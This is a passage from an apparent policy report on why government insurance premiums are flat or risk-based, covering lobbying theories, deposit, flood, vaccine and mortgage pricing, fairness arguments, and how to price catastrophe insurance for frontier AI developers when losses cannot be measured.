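SpaceX carries out most US commercial launches, so a charge per launch would fall mainly on one company. Its smaller competitors get the same free cover and have no reason to complain about a cross-subsidy, because taxpayers fund any subsidy.

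### Why the export minimums have lasted

Leonard and Zeckhauser wrote in 1983 that public insurance had "no mechanism to attune rates to levels of risk." Export credit agencies later developed such a mechanism because each government had a strong reason to object to the others' subsidies. When Italy undercharges for cover, a French exporter may lose an order and complain to its own government. No comparable group is harmed when the United States gives launch companies free cover, and governments have not agreed on a minimum price for that cover.

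Export premiums also fall partly on foreign buyers, who cannot vote, unlike the homeowners who pay flood insurance premiums. An exporter might resist a higher premium if it alone had to pay it, but a common minimum premium raises its competitors' prices too.

The formula makes the agreement easier to enforce because anyone who knows the terms of a loan can calculate its minimum premium, whereas governments could disagree about whether a premium is "adequate." An agency must also notify the other participants in advance if, for example, it rates a private buyer more favorably than the credit rating agencies do. The other participants can then match its terms, so it has little to gain by undercutting them.

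A dispute over aircraft shows that an outsider can be brought in. Brazil and Canada, which both make passenger jets, fought over export credits at the WTO. In response, the participants clarified their rules in 2003 and made them easier for outsiders to apply. Brazil joined the separate agreement on aircraft in 2007. China has less to gain from joining while its agencies can undercut the minimums and keep their terms secret. If other governments respond mainly by matching Chinese prices, the minimums will stop constraining prices in the most competitive markets.

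## What lobbying theory predicts when the insured are many or few

Millions of households buy federal flood insurance and thousands of banks pay for deposit insurance, but one company carries out most US commercial rocket launches. Economists have long argued that the number of parties affected helps determine who wins when a government sets prices. Four theories from the 1960s and 1970s give different accounts of how this happens.

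### Who would lobby among the four firms

Under the $50 million flat premium in the four-firm example, D pays $70 million a year less than it costs to insure, while A overpays by $40 million and B by $30 million. Both sides have the same total at stake, as they must whenever a cross-subsidy stays inside the pool, but one firm receives the whole gain and two share the loss.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than big groups with small ones. A successful campaign benefits every member of a group, including *free riders* who contributed nothing, so a member may pay for it only if its own gain exceeds the cost. If a campaign costs $10 million, D will run one alone to keep the flat premium, and A will run one alone against it, so B can free ride on A's campaign.

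If A and B were replaced by 70 small firms that each overpaid by $1 million, the firms would still lose $70 million together. But none of them would spend $10 million to save $1 million, and each would hope the others would act, so D would keep its discount. If D were replaced by 70 small risky firms instead, A and B would have the advantage, and premiums would follow risk. Olson's argument therefore predicts a flat premium only when the firms that gain from it are fewer, or have more at stake individually, than the firms that pay for it.

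George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry comes to shape rules in its own favor. Stigler expected an industry to use government at the expense of outsiders. For the four firms, the best outcome is free cover at taxpayers' expense. Risk-based premiums would save A $40 million a year and B $30 million, but free cover would save each of them $50 million. Even the safest firms therefore gain more by joining D to seek free cover than by fighting D for risk-based premiums.

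Stigler also thought that small firms have more political influence than one would expect from their market share. That fits the 2010 law that made large banks pay to enlarge the deposit insurance fund.

Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory in 1976 by examining the politician's incentives. A politician who favors one group gains its support but loses some from everyone else, and so stops before any group gets all it wants. Suppose each firm's opposition grows with the square of its bill, so that doubling the bill quadruples the opposition. Charging four firms $50 million each then raises $200 million with the least total opposition. A flat premium can therefore emerge even if nobody lobbies for it.

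That result depends on what firms compare their bills to. If each firm objects only to paying more than it costs to insure, risk-based premiums cause the least anger. If firms object to increases over last year's bill, a flat system tends to stay flat and a risk-based one tends to stay risk-based. Any reform then has to come in small steps, as with the rate caps on flood insurance.

The legal scholar Richard Posner offered a less cynical explanation in a 1971 article, *Taxation by Regulation*. He argued that a legislature can use a cross-subsidy as a hidden tax, making some customers pay for a service it wants others to have. If D supplied the country's hospitals, for example, Congress might want D's insurance to be cheap. It could vote to spend $70 million a year on that, or overcharge A and B by the same amount and avoid a vote on a tax. This can happen without anyone capturing the regulator.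 But the hidden tax works only if A and B cannot buy cheaper cover elsewhere.

### How the programs compare

The table compares these predictions with the main US programs and the international agreement on export credit. "Closer to risk" describes the direction of a change, not whether premiums became actuarially fair.

| Program and date | Who gained | Who paid | How visible the charge was | What happened to prices |
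|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits, 1933–35 | Fragile banks, often small | Stable banks, often large | High to bankers, low to the public | Flat from the start |
| Bank deposits, 1996 | New and fast-growing banks | Older banks that had filled the fund | Low | Flatter |
| Florida's Citizens, 2007 | Its own customers | Other policyholders, after a bad storm | Low until a storm | Flatter |
| Flood, 2014 | Owners facing steep increases | All policyholders, through a surcharge | Low for most homes, at $25 a year | Flatter |
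| Nuclear accidents, 1975 | Taxpayers and riskier plants | Safer plants | Low until an accident | Flat before and after |
| Terrorism, 2002 | Likely targets and their insurers | Commercial policyholders or taxpayers | Low until an attack | Free from the start |
| Rocket launches, 1988 | Launch companies | Taxpayers | Very low | Free from the start |
| Bank deposits, 1991 and 2006 | Safe and older banks | Risky and new banks | Published rates, secret ratings | Closer to risk |
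| Flood, 2012 and 2021 | Taxpayers and overcharged owners | Owners of underpriced homes | High | Closer to risk |
| Export credit, 1997 | Exporters with subsidized rivals | Buyers in risky countries | High | Closer to risk |

The evidence on visibility fits Posner's account. In most of the flat or flattened programs, the people who paid saw a small charge, or none until after a disaster. The flood premium increases of 2012 were easy to see, and Congress undid much of them within two years. But low visibility doesn't prove that a legislature had a public purpose, since a lobby would also want to hide the cost.

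Stigler's theory best fits insurance for rocket launches and terrorism, because taxpayers bear the risk of the largest losses and companies have united in support of free coverage. It fits deposit insurance less well, because banks disagreed about it for decades and so had no single industry interest for the government to serve.

The banks also fit Olson's theory poorly, because in 1933 many small banks defeated a few large ones. In *Federal Deposit Insurance*, Economides, Hubbard and Palia say they think the small banks won because there were more of them. They also studied a 1927 vote in Congress on a law containing branching restrictions that small banks wanted. Representatives from states with poorly capitalized state banks voted for the restrictions, while those from states with well-capitalized national banks generally voted against them. A large group may suffer from free riding, but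 it also has members in many congressional districts.

Hundreds of thousands of households stood to gain in the flood and Florida cases, so the winners were not a small group either. Olson's partial answer was that an organization that already exists for another reason can lobby cheaply. Real estate agents and home builders had national associations long before flood premiums rose, and those associations campaigned for a result that also helped homeowners.

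### Moves toward risk after costly failures

None of the four theories predicted the moves toward risk-based pricing very well. In 1991 Congress repealed the flat rate for banks, even though the weakest banks had benefited from it for more than fifty years and had more to lose from repeal than any single safe bank had to gain. In 2012 Congress voted to raise flood premiums, although the people who would pay more had good reason to object.

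Both laws followed heavy losses, from the bank failures of the 1980s and from Hurricane Katrina. Peltzman's theory can explain this timing, because a large loss makes a hidden transfer visible and increases opposition from those who pay for it. But it can explain the change from flat to risk-based pricing only by assuming that political support shifted. Without a separate measure of that support, the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well.

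Losses also don't always lead to risk-based premiums. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, the government adopted a flat premium for deposit insurance. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Florida's legislators voted for higher premiums at Citizens, the state-run property insurer, and then reversed themselves. The outcome may depend on whether those who would pay more are still around to object. Many of the weakest banks had closed by 1991, when Congress required risk-based premiums for deposit insurance, while Florida's coastal homeowners were still there and voting.

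The theories also leave out the insurer, which may want to stay solvent. The FDIC and FEMA themselves pushed for risk-based premiums, and other governments pushed for them in export credit. There is little sign in any of these cases that overcharged customers organized to demand fairer prices.

### The same mortgage rate in every city

The best measurement of a politically protected flat price comes from US home loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. The fee they charge lenders is effectively an insurance premium, which borrowers pay through their interest rates.

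In *Regional Redistribution through the US Mortgage Market*, Hurst, Keys and colleagues (2016) asked whether borrowers paid more in cities where default was more likely. For comparison, they used fixed-rate loans slightly too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy. Private firms packaged those loans for investors, who had no guarantee and so cared about default. The main comparison covered 70,327 loans of each kind, made from 2001 to 2006 in the same 106 metropolitan areas, with similar credit scores and down payments.

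The researchers adjusted interest rates for each borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and the date, then compared the remaining differences with each area's recent default rate on Fannie and Freddie loans. Where that default rate was one percentage point higher, interest rates were about 0.31 percentage points higher on private loans but only 0.035 points higher on Fannie and Freddie loans, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference in pricing appeared right at the size limit and remained after the researchers accounted for early repayment.

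Fannie and Freddie's own past defaults predicted regional risk, and private lenders were already charging for it, so ignorance cannot explain the uniform rate. The two companies charged more for low credit scores and small down payments, but not for riskier regions.

Hurst and colleagues estimated what interest rates would have been in 2007–2009 if the two companies had priced local risk as private lenders did. In an area one standard deviation safer than average, rates would have been about 0.15 percentage points lower. A family there with a $200,000 loan was overpaying by roughly $300 a year, probably without knowing it. Over the expected life of the loans made in those three years, these differences transferred $14.5 billion between regions.

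A second estimate, of about $47 billion, comes from a model of how households borrow, buy homes and spend. It is larger mainly because cheaper loans also support house prices and incomes in struggling regions. In the model, the policy cost households in a region with an unusually strong economy the equivalent of a one-time payment of $1,000 each, and gave households in an unusually weak region the equivalent of $900 each. The $47 billion estimate is less certain because it depends on assumptions about behavior as well as on observed loans.

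Private lenders could not easily win over the overcharged borrowers. Fannie and Freddie's size, and the belief that the government would rescue them, made their loans 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points cheaper than similar private ones. In most safe areas that advantage exceeded the overcharge, which protected the hidden tax from competition, as Posner's theory requires.

The researchers conclude that political pressure is the most reasonable explanation, and they cite two policy reversals. In January 2008 Fannie and Freddie began to require larger down payments where house prices were falling, lowering the maximum loan from 95% to 90% of a home's value. They dropped the policy in May, after real estate agents, home builders and housing advocates protested.

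In 2012 the companies' regulator proposed an upfront fee of 0.25%, or $500 on a $200,000 loan, in five states where foreclosure took longest. The governor of Illinois objected, and the regulator removed Illinois from the list in December 2013. A month later, after more political pressure, it postponed the fee indefinitely everywhere.

Neither plan would have set interest rates by local default risk, so this evidence for political pressure is indirect. The uniform rate can also be interpreted more favorably, as a policy that partly insures households against local recessions. The transfers go to whichever regions are doing badly, and a region that pays in one decade may receive in another.

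### Thirty banks that watched one another

Free riding affects safety as well as lobbying. Calomiris and White compare six states that set up systems before the Civil War in which banks guaranteed one another's debts. The systems in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa each had a limited number of member banks, typically about thirty, and lasted a long time with almost no losses until a federal tax on state banknotes ended them. The systems in New York, Vermont and Michigan had many more members, and all three were insolvent by the 1840s.

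Suppose watching one bank closely costs $1,000 a year and reduces the group's expected losses by $60,000. In a group of 30 banks that share losses equally, a member that does the watching saves $2,000, which is more than it spends. In a group of 600 it saves only $100, so it leaves the watching to others.

The three successful state systems differed from the failed ones in more than size. Their banks had unlimited liability for one another's debts and broad powers to enforce their own rules, while the failed systems limited what each member owed and relied on weak government supervision. Six systems are too few to separate these causes, but they are connected, because a bank would be foolish to accept unlimited liability for hundreds of others it could not watch. The state systems that collapsed in the 1920s had hundreds of members and had copied the failed design.

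Calomiris and White credit the successes to mutual policing rather than risk-based premiums. A small group may therefore have less need for such premiums if its members can discipline one another.

### A vaccine tax that became flat

A tax on each dose funds a federal program that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines. By 1993, four private companies made nearly all the childhood vaccines used in the United States, and Merck was the only supplier of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, according to *Investing in New and Improved Vaccines* (National Academies Press). Taxing each vaccine at a different rate therefore came close to setting a separate rate for each company.

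The tax began with rates based on risk, which at least one manufacturer had requested. The drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported in 1986 that Merck wanted the tax "weighted to reflect the differences in adverse experiences among vaccines." A bill introduced that July would have set the tax at $1.52 for MMR, $1.56 for each dose of the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) vaccine, and 10 cents or less for polio. Merck was therefore endorsing a high rate on its own MMR vaccine. It may have done so because the Justice Department and the White House budget office objected to the program's cost, and a tax that covered the cost would help answer their objections.

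Congress enacted the tax in December 1987, and in 1997 it replaced the varied rates with 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose, 1987 law | Tax per dose, 1997 law |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| MMR | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus only | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The federal health department had proposed a flat rate two years earlier. Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments* describes a July 1995 plan to charge 51 cents per disease, which would have cut the industry's payments in half. The government was a large buyer of vaccines, and the plan would have saved one of its programs $46.8 million in the following fiscal year.

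President Clinton's budget proposed the 51-cent rate again in 1997. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997) explains that the program had already settled most claims for older injuries, so its fund needed less money. This is a reason to lower the tax, but not to make it flat.

Congress made the tax flat because medical researchers believed the data could not support fine distinctions between vaccines, and because it thought a single rate would be simpler. The uncertainty was a good reason not to tax DPT 12 cents more than MMR, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap between $4.56 and 6 cents, unless the original estimates were badly wrong. The change removed little incentive for safety, because the old rate applied to every vaccine with a pertussis component. A company that developed a safer version would still have owed $4.56.

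The change also suited the manufacturers, though this does not show that they asked for it. Merck's tax on an MMR dose fell by $2.19. Lederle, the only supplier of oral polio vaccine in 1993, owed 46 cents more on each polio dose but $2.31 less on each DPT dose. Because the total tax was falling, Congress could flatten the rates without clearly hurting any of the main companies.

The same law extended the tax to vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox and the bacterium Hib, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (1997). A later bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Vaccinate America's Children Now Act*, would have cut the rate to 25 cents for every vaccine. Its sponsors wanted to lower the tax rather than return to rates based on risk.

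### What a small group changes

Olson's argument gives no reason to expect a general tendency toward a flat premium among four firms. When there are few payers, overcharged firms can afford to lobby just as undercharged ones can, so D loses the advantage it has over 70 scattered opponents. But the vaccine companies show that overcharged firms may not bother. Manufacturers passed the tax on to the states and others who bought their vaccines, so its distribution mattered less to them than if they had borne it themselves.

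A company's ability to pass on a charge to customers depends on its competitors. Merck had no rival in MMR vaccine, so a high rate on that product put it at no disadvantage. If A and D sold the same service, D could not easily raise its prices to recover a $120 million premium while A paid $10 million. D would have good reason to fight risk-based premiums, and A would have a commercial reason to support them.

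But A has that reason only if the government insists on charging somebody. If free cover is available, all four firms want it, and a small group can agree quickly. Free cover would also weaken the one clear safety advantage of a small group. The thirty banks in Indiana watched one another because they would have to pay for one another's failures. They would have had much less reason to watch if the state had promised to pay instead.

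## Is it fair to charge more for higher risk?

Homeowners who want cheaper flood insurance often call a lower premium fair, and the people who would have to subsidize it call it unfair. Both sides can be sincere, because they may disagree about what insurance is for.

*A Mutual Aid Society?* (Jost 2012) describes two principles that Deborah Stone contrasted in a 1993 article on health insurance. Under *actuarial fairness*, "each person should pay for his own risk." Under mutual aid, or *solidarity*, members of a pool share the cost of misfortune, regardless of who was most likely to suffer it. The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham wrote in 1985 that people always seem drawn to both principles in their attitudes toward insurance.

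### The case for paying your own way

In the example of the four firms, Firm A pays $40 million a year more than it costs to insure, and most of the excess subsidizes Firm D. If A is safe because it spends heavily on precautions, the flat premium makes it pay for D's lack of precautions on top of its own spending.

The argument for charging more for higher risk is strong when the safer party earned its low risk. But actuarial fairness, as *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (Landes, 2015) describes it, requires premiums to match expected losses as closely as possible, whatever the reason for the difference in risk. Few people apply that rule elsewhere. Delivery companies, for example, often charge the same price to customers who cost different amounts to serve, and hardly anyone calls it theft. Daniels (1990) criticized health insurers for treating actuarial fairness as an obvious requirement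 of social fairness when they excluded people at high risk of HIV.

An expected loss is also an average for a group. If 1% of similar houses suffer $100,000 of flood damage each year, the insurer needs $1,000 a year from each house, but a better map could put the same house in a different group. *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) instead defines the fair price as whatever the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. Under this definition, a premium can be fair even if later evidence shows that it was too high.

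In *Premium Justice*, Pantin (2025) defends risk-based pricing on grounds of equality. Pantin imagines two men, Charles and David, who would each pay up to 25% more than their expected medical costs for full health insurance. Charles has a genetic disease. A flat premium of $4,250 would cover both men's costs, and both would buy at that price.

| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
| Expected medical costs | $5,000 | $3,500 |
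| Most he would pay for insurance | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain under a flat premium of $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected cost | $1,250 | $875 |

The total gain is $2,125 either way, but risk-based premiums divide it more evenly. Pantin argues that neither man has a better claim to the gain, because the insurance wouldn't be possible without both of them.

However, if equal gains are the goal, Charles should pay even more than he costs to insure. Premiums of $5,187.50 for Charles and $3,312.50 for David would give each a gain of $1,062.50, but few people would think it fair to overcharge the sicker man. The argument also takes Charles's disease as given and is only about how to divide the gains from insurance. Believers in solidarity want insurance to help make up for the disease itself. Pantin would in principle leave that to taxes, but admits that charging people more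 for their race or genes would feel cruel.

### The case for sharing misfortune

Nobody chooses their genes, and many people live near a river because they grew up there or can't afford to live elsewhere. O'Neill and O'Neill argue that social justice requires a flood insurance system that guarantees access for vulnerable households. Their concern becomes more pressing as predictions become more accurate. If insurers could foresee every flood, each household's actuarially fair premium would equal its own losses, and insurance would no longer spread losses across households.

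Pooling can also protect more of the people who suffer losses. *Loss Coverage as a Public Policy Objective for Risk Classification Schemes* (Thomas, 2008) gives an example with 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of a loss and 2,000 who each have a 4% chance. If each group pays its own expected cost and half of each group buys insurance, half of all losses are covered. Under a single premium, some low-risk people leave and some high-risk people join. If 40% of the low-risk group and 75% of the high-risk group buy, insurance covers 56% of losses, even though fewer people have it. But if only 20% of the low-risk group buy, insurance covers just 44% of losses.

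This second argument therefore depends on how easily low-risk customers leave. It doesn't apply to compulsory insurance, which covers everyone at any price.

### Which price differences people accept

Many people combine the two principles by asking whether someone chose the risk. In the RAND study *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance*, Dixon and Anderson (2024) surveyed a representative sample of US adults. About 60% supported higher health premiums for people who use illegal drugs, but only 6% supported them for people with certain genetic disorders, according to Claims Journal (2024).

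About two-thirds of respondents supported higher flood insurance premiums for houses at higher risk. Support fell below 40% when the owner had a low income and few assets. More than half preferred a plan in which homeowners in low-risk areas paid $500 or $1,000 extra to reduce premiums in high-risk areas. Those amounts are at least 20 times the $25 Congress added to most homeowners' flood premiums in 2014, but the respondents did not have to pay them.

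People care about more than choice. *That's Not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance* (Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people also objected to premiums based on social categories such as gender, or on facts with no clear link to the loss. For example, people who move often may make more car insurance claims, but they may be moving for better jobs.

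It can be hard to tell whether someone chose a risk. *Who should pay for climate insurance?* (Hamilton, 2026) found Australians fairly evenly divided over whether people in disaster-prone areas who can't get home insurance should move instead of asking for subsidies. These surveys were mainly about people and their homes, so they provide little evidence of what the public would think fair for companies.

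Even when policyholders clearly did not choose their risk, a flat premium may help the wrong people. Pantin describes poor families in modest houses beside a fire-prone forest and rich families who inherited mansions in a safe area. A ban on pricing by any unchosen characteristic would stop insurers from charging the poor families more for fire risk, but also from charging them less for their cheaper houses.

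### One rate for the whole of France

France openly bases its natural catastrophe insurance on solidarity. The preamble to its 1946 constitution proclaims the solidarity and equality of all French people in bearing the costs of national calamities. Since 1982, ordinary home, business and car insurance has had to include cover for floods and certain other natural catastrophes. The scheme has also covered drought damage since 1989.

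French policyholders pay for natural disaster cover through a surcharge set at uniform national rates. *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, gives the rates as 20% of the premium for home and business insurance and 9% of the theft and fire premium for cars. The government raised these rates from 12% and 6% in January 2025, which was expected to increase the average household's cost from €25 to about €40 a year.

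If a house on a riverbank and a house on a hill each cost €200 a year to insure against ordinary losses, both owners pay a €40 surcharge. The surcharge can still vary somewhat with risk, because private insurers set the premium it is based on and may charge more in exposed areas.

The scheme has made catastrophe cover nearly universal in mainland France, where 97% of homes have it. The state-owned reinsurer, CCR, estimates that without the scheme this cover would cost ten times as much in the French Antilles. But a uniform rate does not guarantee that people buy the underlying policy. In the overseas territory of Mayotte, only 6% of households are covered.

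*One Price Fits All?* (Espegren, 2026) estimates that under Norway's uniform premium, the owner of a typical home in a flood zone, insured for about $480,000, pays about $8 a year for flood cover that should cost $109. An owner outside the flood zones overpays by only an estimated $6 or $7. Many owners each pay a little extra to fund a large discount for a few, which makes solidarity easier to accept.

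The main drawback of flat pricing is that owners have less reason to avoid danger. France makes policyholders pay the first €380 of most losses and the first €1,520 of damage from shrinking clay soil, and it restricts building in some risky areas. But in 2023 about a quarter of people in potentially flood-prone parts of mainland France lived outside the areas covered by flood prevention plans, and more than half of the plans were over ten years old. Regulation therefore only partly replaces the incentive that risk-based premiums would give owners.

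Parliament adopted a bill to adapt disaster insurance on December 4, 2026, according to MoneyVox's *Catastrophe naturelle* (2026). The version debated in committee would have let insurers raise the surcharge for second homes and very valuable business property in risk zones, according to the Assemblée nationale. The left-wing party La France insoumise did not defend a discount for owners of seaside villas either, but its amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed basing the higher charge on ability to pay instead of location.

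### Profitable companies and outside victims

Unlike a person who inherits genetic risks, a company takes on its risks by choosing its business, and its shareholders can spread their money across other companies. D's shareholders therefore have no obvious claim to $70 million a year from A and B.

The claim is even weaker when the victims are outsiders. Thomas notes that governments often make liability insurance compulsory to protect third parties. Solidarity with those victims requires somebody to pay them, but it does not require a flat premium. After a $10 billion catastrophe, they would receive the same amount whether D had been paying $50 million a year or $120 million. The flat premium could harm them, because it gives D less reason to prevent the catastrophe.

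The case for companies sharing costs regardless of risk is stronger for terrorism. Attackers may choose an office tower because it symbolizes the country, and its owner can do little about that, so sharing the cost nationally resembles paying for defense. This reasoning does not apply to an accident that a company could have prevented.

Small and new firms have a separate fairness claim, but it is usually against equal charges. Suppose a fifth firm, E, has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, an expected cost of $5 million a year. E would pay $41 million if all five firms split the total expected cost equally, but only $5 million under a risk-based premium.

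A new firm may also pay extra because it hasn't had time to build a safety record. It can reasonably object to that extra charge, and a temporary discount could address the objection. But new firms can also actually be riskier, as new US banks were when they paid nothing for deposit insurance. If a government wants to help new firms because competition benefits the public, it should use public money rather than charge their competitors more.

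### Investments made under the old rules

Someone who built a house when the government promised cheap insurance has a stronger claim to low premiums than someone who builds after the promise ends. Kunreuther and Pauly consider a sudden premium increase a fairness problem in itself. These points support giving existing owners time to adjust, but not giving every future owner a discount.

Ending the discount when a house is sold, as the 2012 flood law did, still costs the current owner money, because the sale price falls. Announcing a gradual increase years in advance spreads that loss and gives owners time to reduce their risk.

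Chalkias and colleagues studied a national insurance pool, which they call Fair Inc., that caps premiums for high-risk homes and funds the discount through a levy on other policyholders. The scheme is supposed to prepare the market for a return to risk-based pricing. It has an end date, which gives homeowners advance notice of the change, though a legislature could extend it.

Companies can make the same argument if they own assets that last for decades, such as nuclear reactors. The argument is much weaker for a company that can redesign its product within a year.

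### Risk-based premiums with help for the poor

Kunreuther and Pauly propose a compromise in which everyone's premium reflects risk, but homeowners receive a voucher or tax credit if their premium exceeds a set share of their income or housing costs. People can then see from their premium how dangerous their location is, and public money goes to those who need it.

Suppose a family's flood premium is $4,000 a year and the government gives the family a $2,000 voucher after deciding it can afford the other $2,000. Raising the house would cut the premium to $1,500, and a loan for the work would cost $1,200 a year. If the family kept the full voucher, its yearly cost would fall from $2,000 to $700. But if the voucher covers only the part of the premium above $2,000, the family would lose the voucher and pay $2,700, so it would not raise the house. Kunreuther and Pauly's proposal can avoid this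 problem because the voucher could also help repay the loan.

*Reasonable and Risk-Based?*, a study of households in New York City's high-risk flood zones, found that replacing existing subsidies with risk-based premiums and help for low-income households could save federal taxpayers up to $183 million a year in that city alone.

Legislatures still seldom choose this compromise. A voucher appears in the budget, unlike the hidden tax Posner described. Better-off homeowners also lose their discount and get nothing in return, which helps explain why Congress capped flood premiums for rich and poor alike. Some officials may not want to check every applicant's income.

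Supporters of solidarity also have reason to be cautious, because a legislature could raise premiums now and cut the vouchers later. Pantin accepts that the case against risk-based pricing is strong where insurance rules are the only politically possible way to meet basic needs.

Means testing does not work as well for companies. A company with no profit may be badly run or spending heavily to grow, and neither is like a person being poor.

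### Telling fairness from self-interest

An argument about fairness can be right even if the person making it would gain. The Louisiana woman who could not sell her house had a real grievance as well as a financial interest. But the proposed remedy has to fit the grievance. An argument about families who couldn't afford their premiums did not justify Congress's refunds to owners of vacation homes.

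It also helps to offer a remedy that addresses the complaint without a permanent subsidy. If D says a sudden $120 million premium would be unfair, the government could phase it in over several years or lend D the money for safety improvements. If D rejects both and insists on the flat premium, it probably wants the $70 million.

Those who defend actuarial fairness deserve the same scrutiny. Pantin describes the legal scholar Tom Baker's objection that insurers defend their right to classify customers by risk only as far as it suits their business, and do not argue that each low-risk customer has a right to an accurate price. Pantin replies that the insurers' motives do not make the principle wrong. But those motives do matter when judging what a company will support. If A calls it unfair to subsidize D but gladly accepts free cover from taxpayers, it objects only to the subsidies it has to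 pay for.

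## Can premiums differ when nobody can measure the risk?

An insurer can charge by risk only if it can tell which customers are riskier. Banks fail and houses flood often enough to leave records an insurer can study. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no comparable record of catastrophes. This lack of data is the best argument for charging them all the same premium.

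### The case for one price

Analysts cannot list all the catastrophes that might happen with frontier AI, so they cannot give each one a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with new drugs. A drug company may not know how often its product will damage patients' livers, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs.

Suppose a government charged one developer $120 million a year and another $10 million. The first developer could argue in court that the difference was arbitrary, and the insurer would have no past losses to cite in its defense. Ten states made that argument against FEMA's new flood premiums, even though FEMA had decades of claims data.

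Developers could also lower their bills by improving whatever the insurer measured, even if their models became no safer. For example, if the insurer gave discounts for published safety policies, developers would publish more of them. A flat premium largely avoids both problems.

### How little a clean record proves

Actuaries have a standard formula for how much a customer's own record should affect its premium. Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived it without assuming any particular pattern of losses. The formula estimates a firm's risk as a weighted average:

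estimated risk = *Z* × the firm's own record + (1 − *Z*) × the group's average

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of years on record, and *k* is the average variance of a firm's yearly outcomes divided by the variance of true risk between firms. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average, so *k* compares luck with real differences between firms. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, explains that when luck causes much more of the variation than real differences do, *k* is large and a firm's own record gets little weight.

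Suppose that developers have an average 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between them.

1. In any year, a developer either causes a catastrophe (counted as 1) or does not (counted as 0). If its chance is *p*, the variance of that outcome is *p* − *p*².
2. The average of *p* is 0.01. The average of *p*² is the square of that average plus the variance between firms, or 0.0001 + 0.000025 = 0.000125. The average yearly variance is therefore 0.01 − 0.000125 = 0.009875.
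3. The variance of true risk between firms is 0.005², or 0.000025.
4. Dividing 0.009875 by 0.000025 gives a *k* of 395.
5. After five years, *Z* is 5 / (5 + 395), or 1.25%.

Five clean years therefore lower a developer's estimated risk from 1% to 0.9875%. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the developer's premium falls from $100 million to $98.75 million. The developer's record would need to cover 395 years to count as much as the group's average.

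There is about a 90% chance that none of the four firms from the earlier example causes a catastrophe in five years. If none does, the formula again gives each firm the same premium, about $49 million, although A costs $10 million a year to insure and D costs $120 million.

The formula also assumes that a firm's risk stays the same from year to year. Bühlmann considered risks that change over time an important problem for future work. A developer that replaces its models every few months may pose a very different risk than it did five years ago, so its old record is an even weaker guide to its current risk than the formula implies. Without any losses to study, the insurer would also have to guess the 1% average and the 0.5-point spread.

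Even when *Z* is low, an insurer can charge firms different premiums. It should give most of the weight to the rate for a firm's group, but it can put different firms in different groups. Car insurers charge a teenager more than a 40-year-old before either has had an accident, because they know something about what causes accidents.

### How the FDIC priced without failures

The FDIC had few recent bank failures to learn from when it set its 2007 premiums for small, healthy banks. As Garnett and colleagues describe, it based them on the estimated chance that examiners would lower a bank's rating to 3 or worse within a year.

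The agency used data from 1984 to 2005 to measure how later downgrades were related to examiners' component ratings and to five financial ratios covering capital, profits, overdue loans and loan losses. It then converted each bank's predicted risk into a premium between 5 and 7 basis points.

About 45% of these banks paid the minimum, because the FDIC's research showed that roughly the safest half had the same very low risk of a downgrade. About 5% paid the maximum, and the rest paid something in between. The FDIC varied its prices only where it could tell banks' risks apart.

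The bank failures that followed showed that this formula ranked banks better than chance, though less accurately than its replacement.

The FDIC also took steps against gaming and bad judgment. It left banks' reserves for expected loan losses out of the model because a bank could otherwise have cut its premium by setting aside less money. For large banks, it allowed itself to adjust a premium based on other evidence, but by no more than half a basis point. It also published a spreadsheet that bankers could use to estimate their future premiums.

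An AI insurer would face a similar problem if it raised premiums whenever a test found a dangerous capability in a model, because developers would then have a reason to test less. The insurer could require the tests, or charge a developer that skipped one the same premium as if the test had found the capability.

Warning signs help because they occur more often than catastrophes. Suppose developers average a 20% chance of a serious near miss each year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across developers. Then *k* is only 15, and five years of records get a weight of 25% instead of 1.25%. But that weight applies to an estimate of near misses, which helps predict catastrophes only if developers with more near misses are also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

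The FDIC could check whether ratings predicted bank failures, because it had thousands of banks to compare and the failures of the 1980s had shown that poorly rated banks failed more often. An AI insurer would have only a handful of developers to compare, and nobody has yet shown which warning signs precede an AI catastrophe.

### Paying experts to be honest

Trout proposes using expert opinion where the risk can't be measured. Under his 2024 plan, every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to buy government cover and pay a fee for each training run. Size here means *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and respondents to a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would estimate how likely those disasters are. The respondents would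 include independent experts and the developers themselves, who know things about their models that outsiders do not.

It is hard to get honest answers about a disaster that may take decades or never happen, because nobody can check them. Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Respondents earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted.

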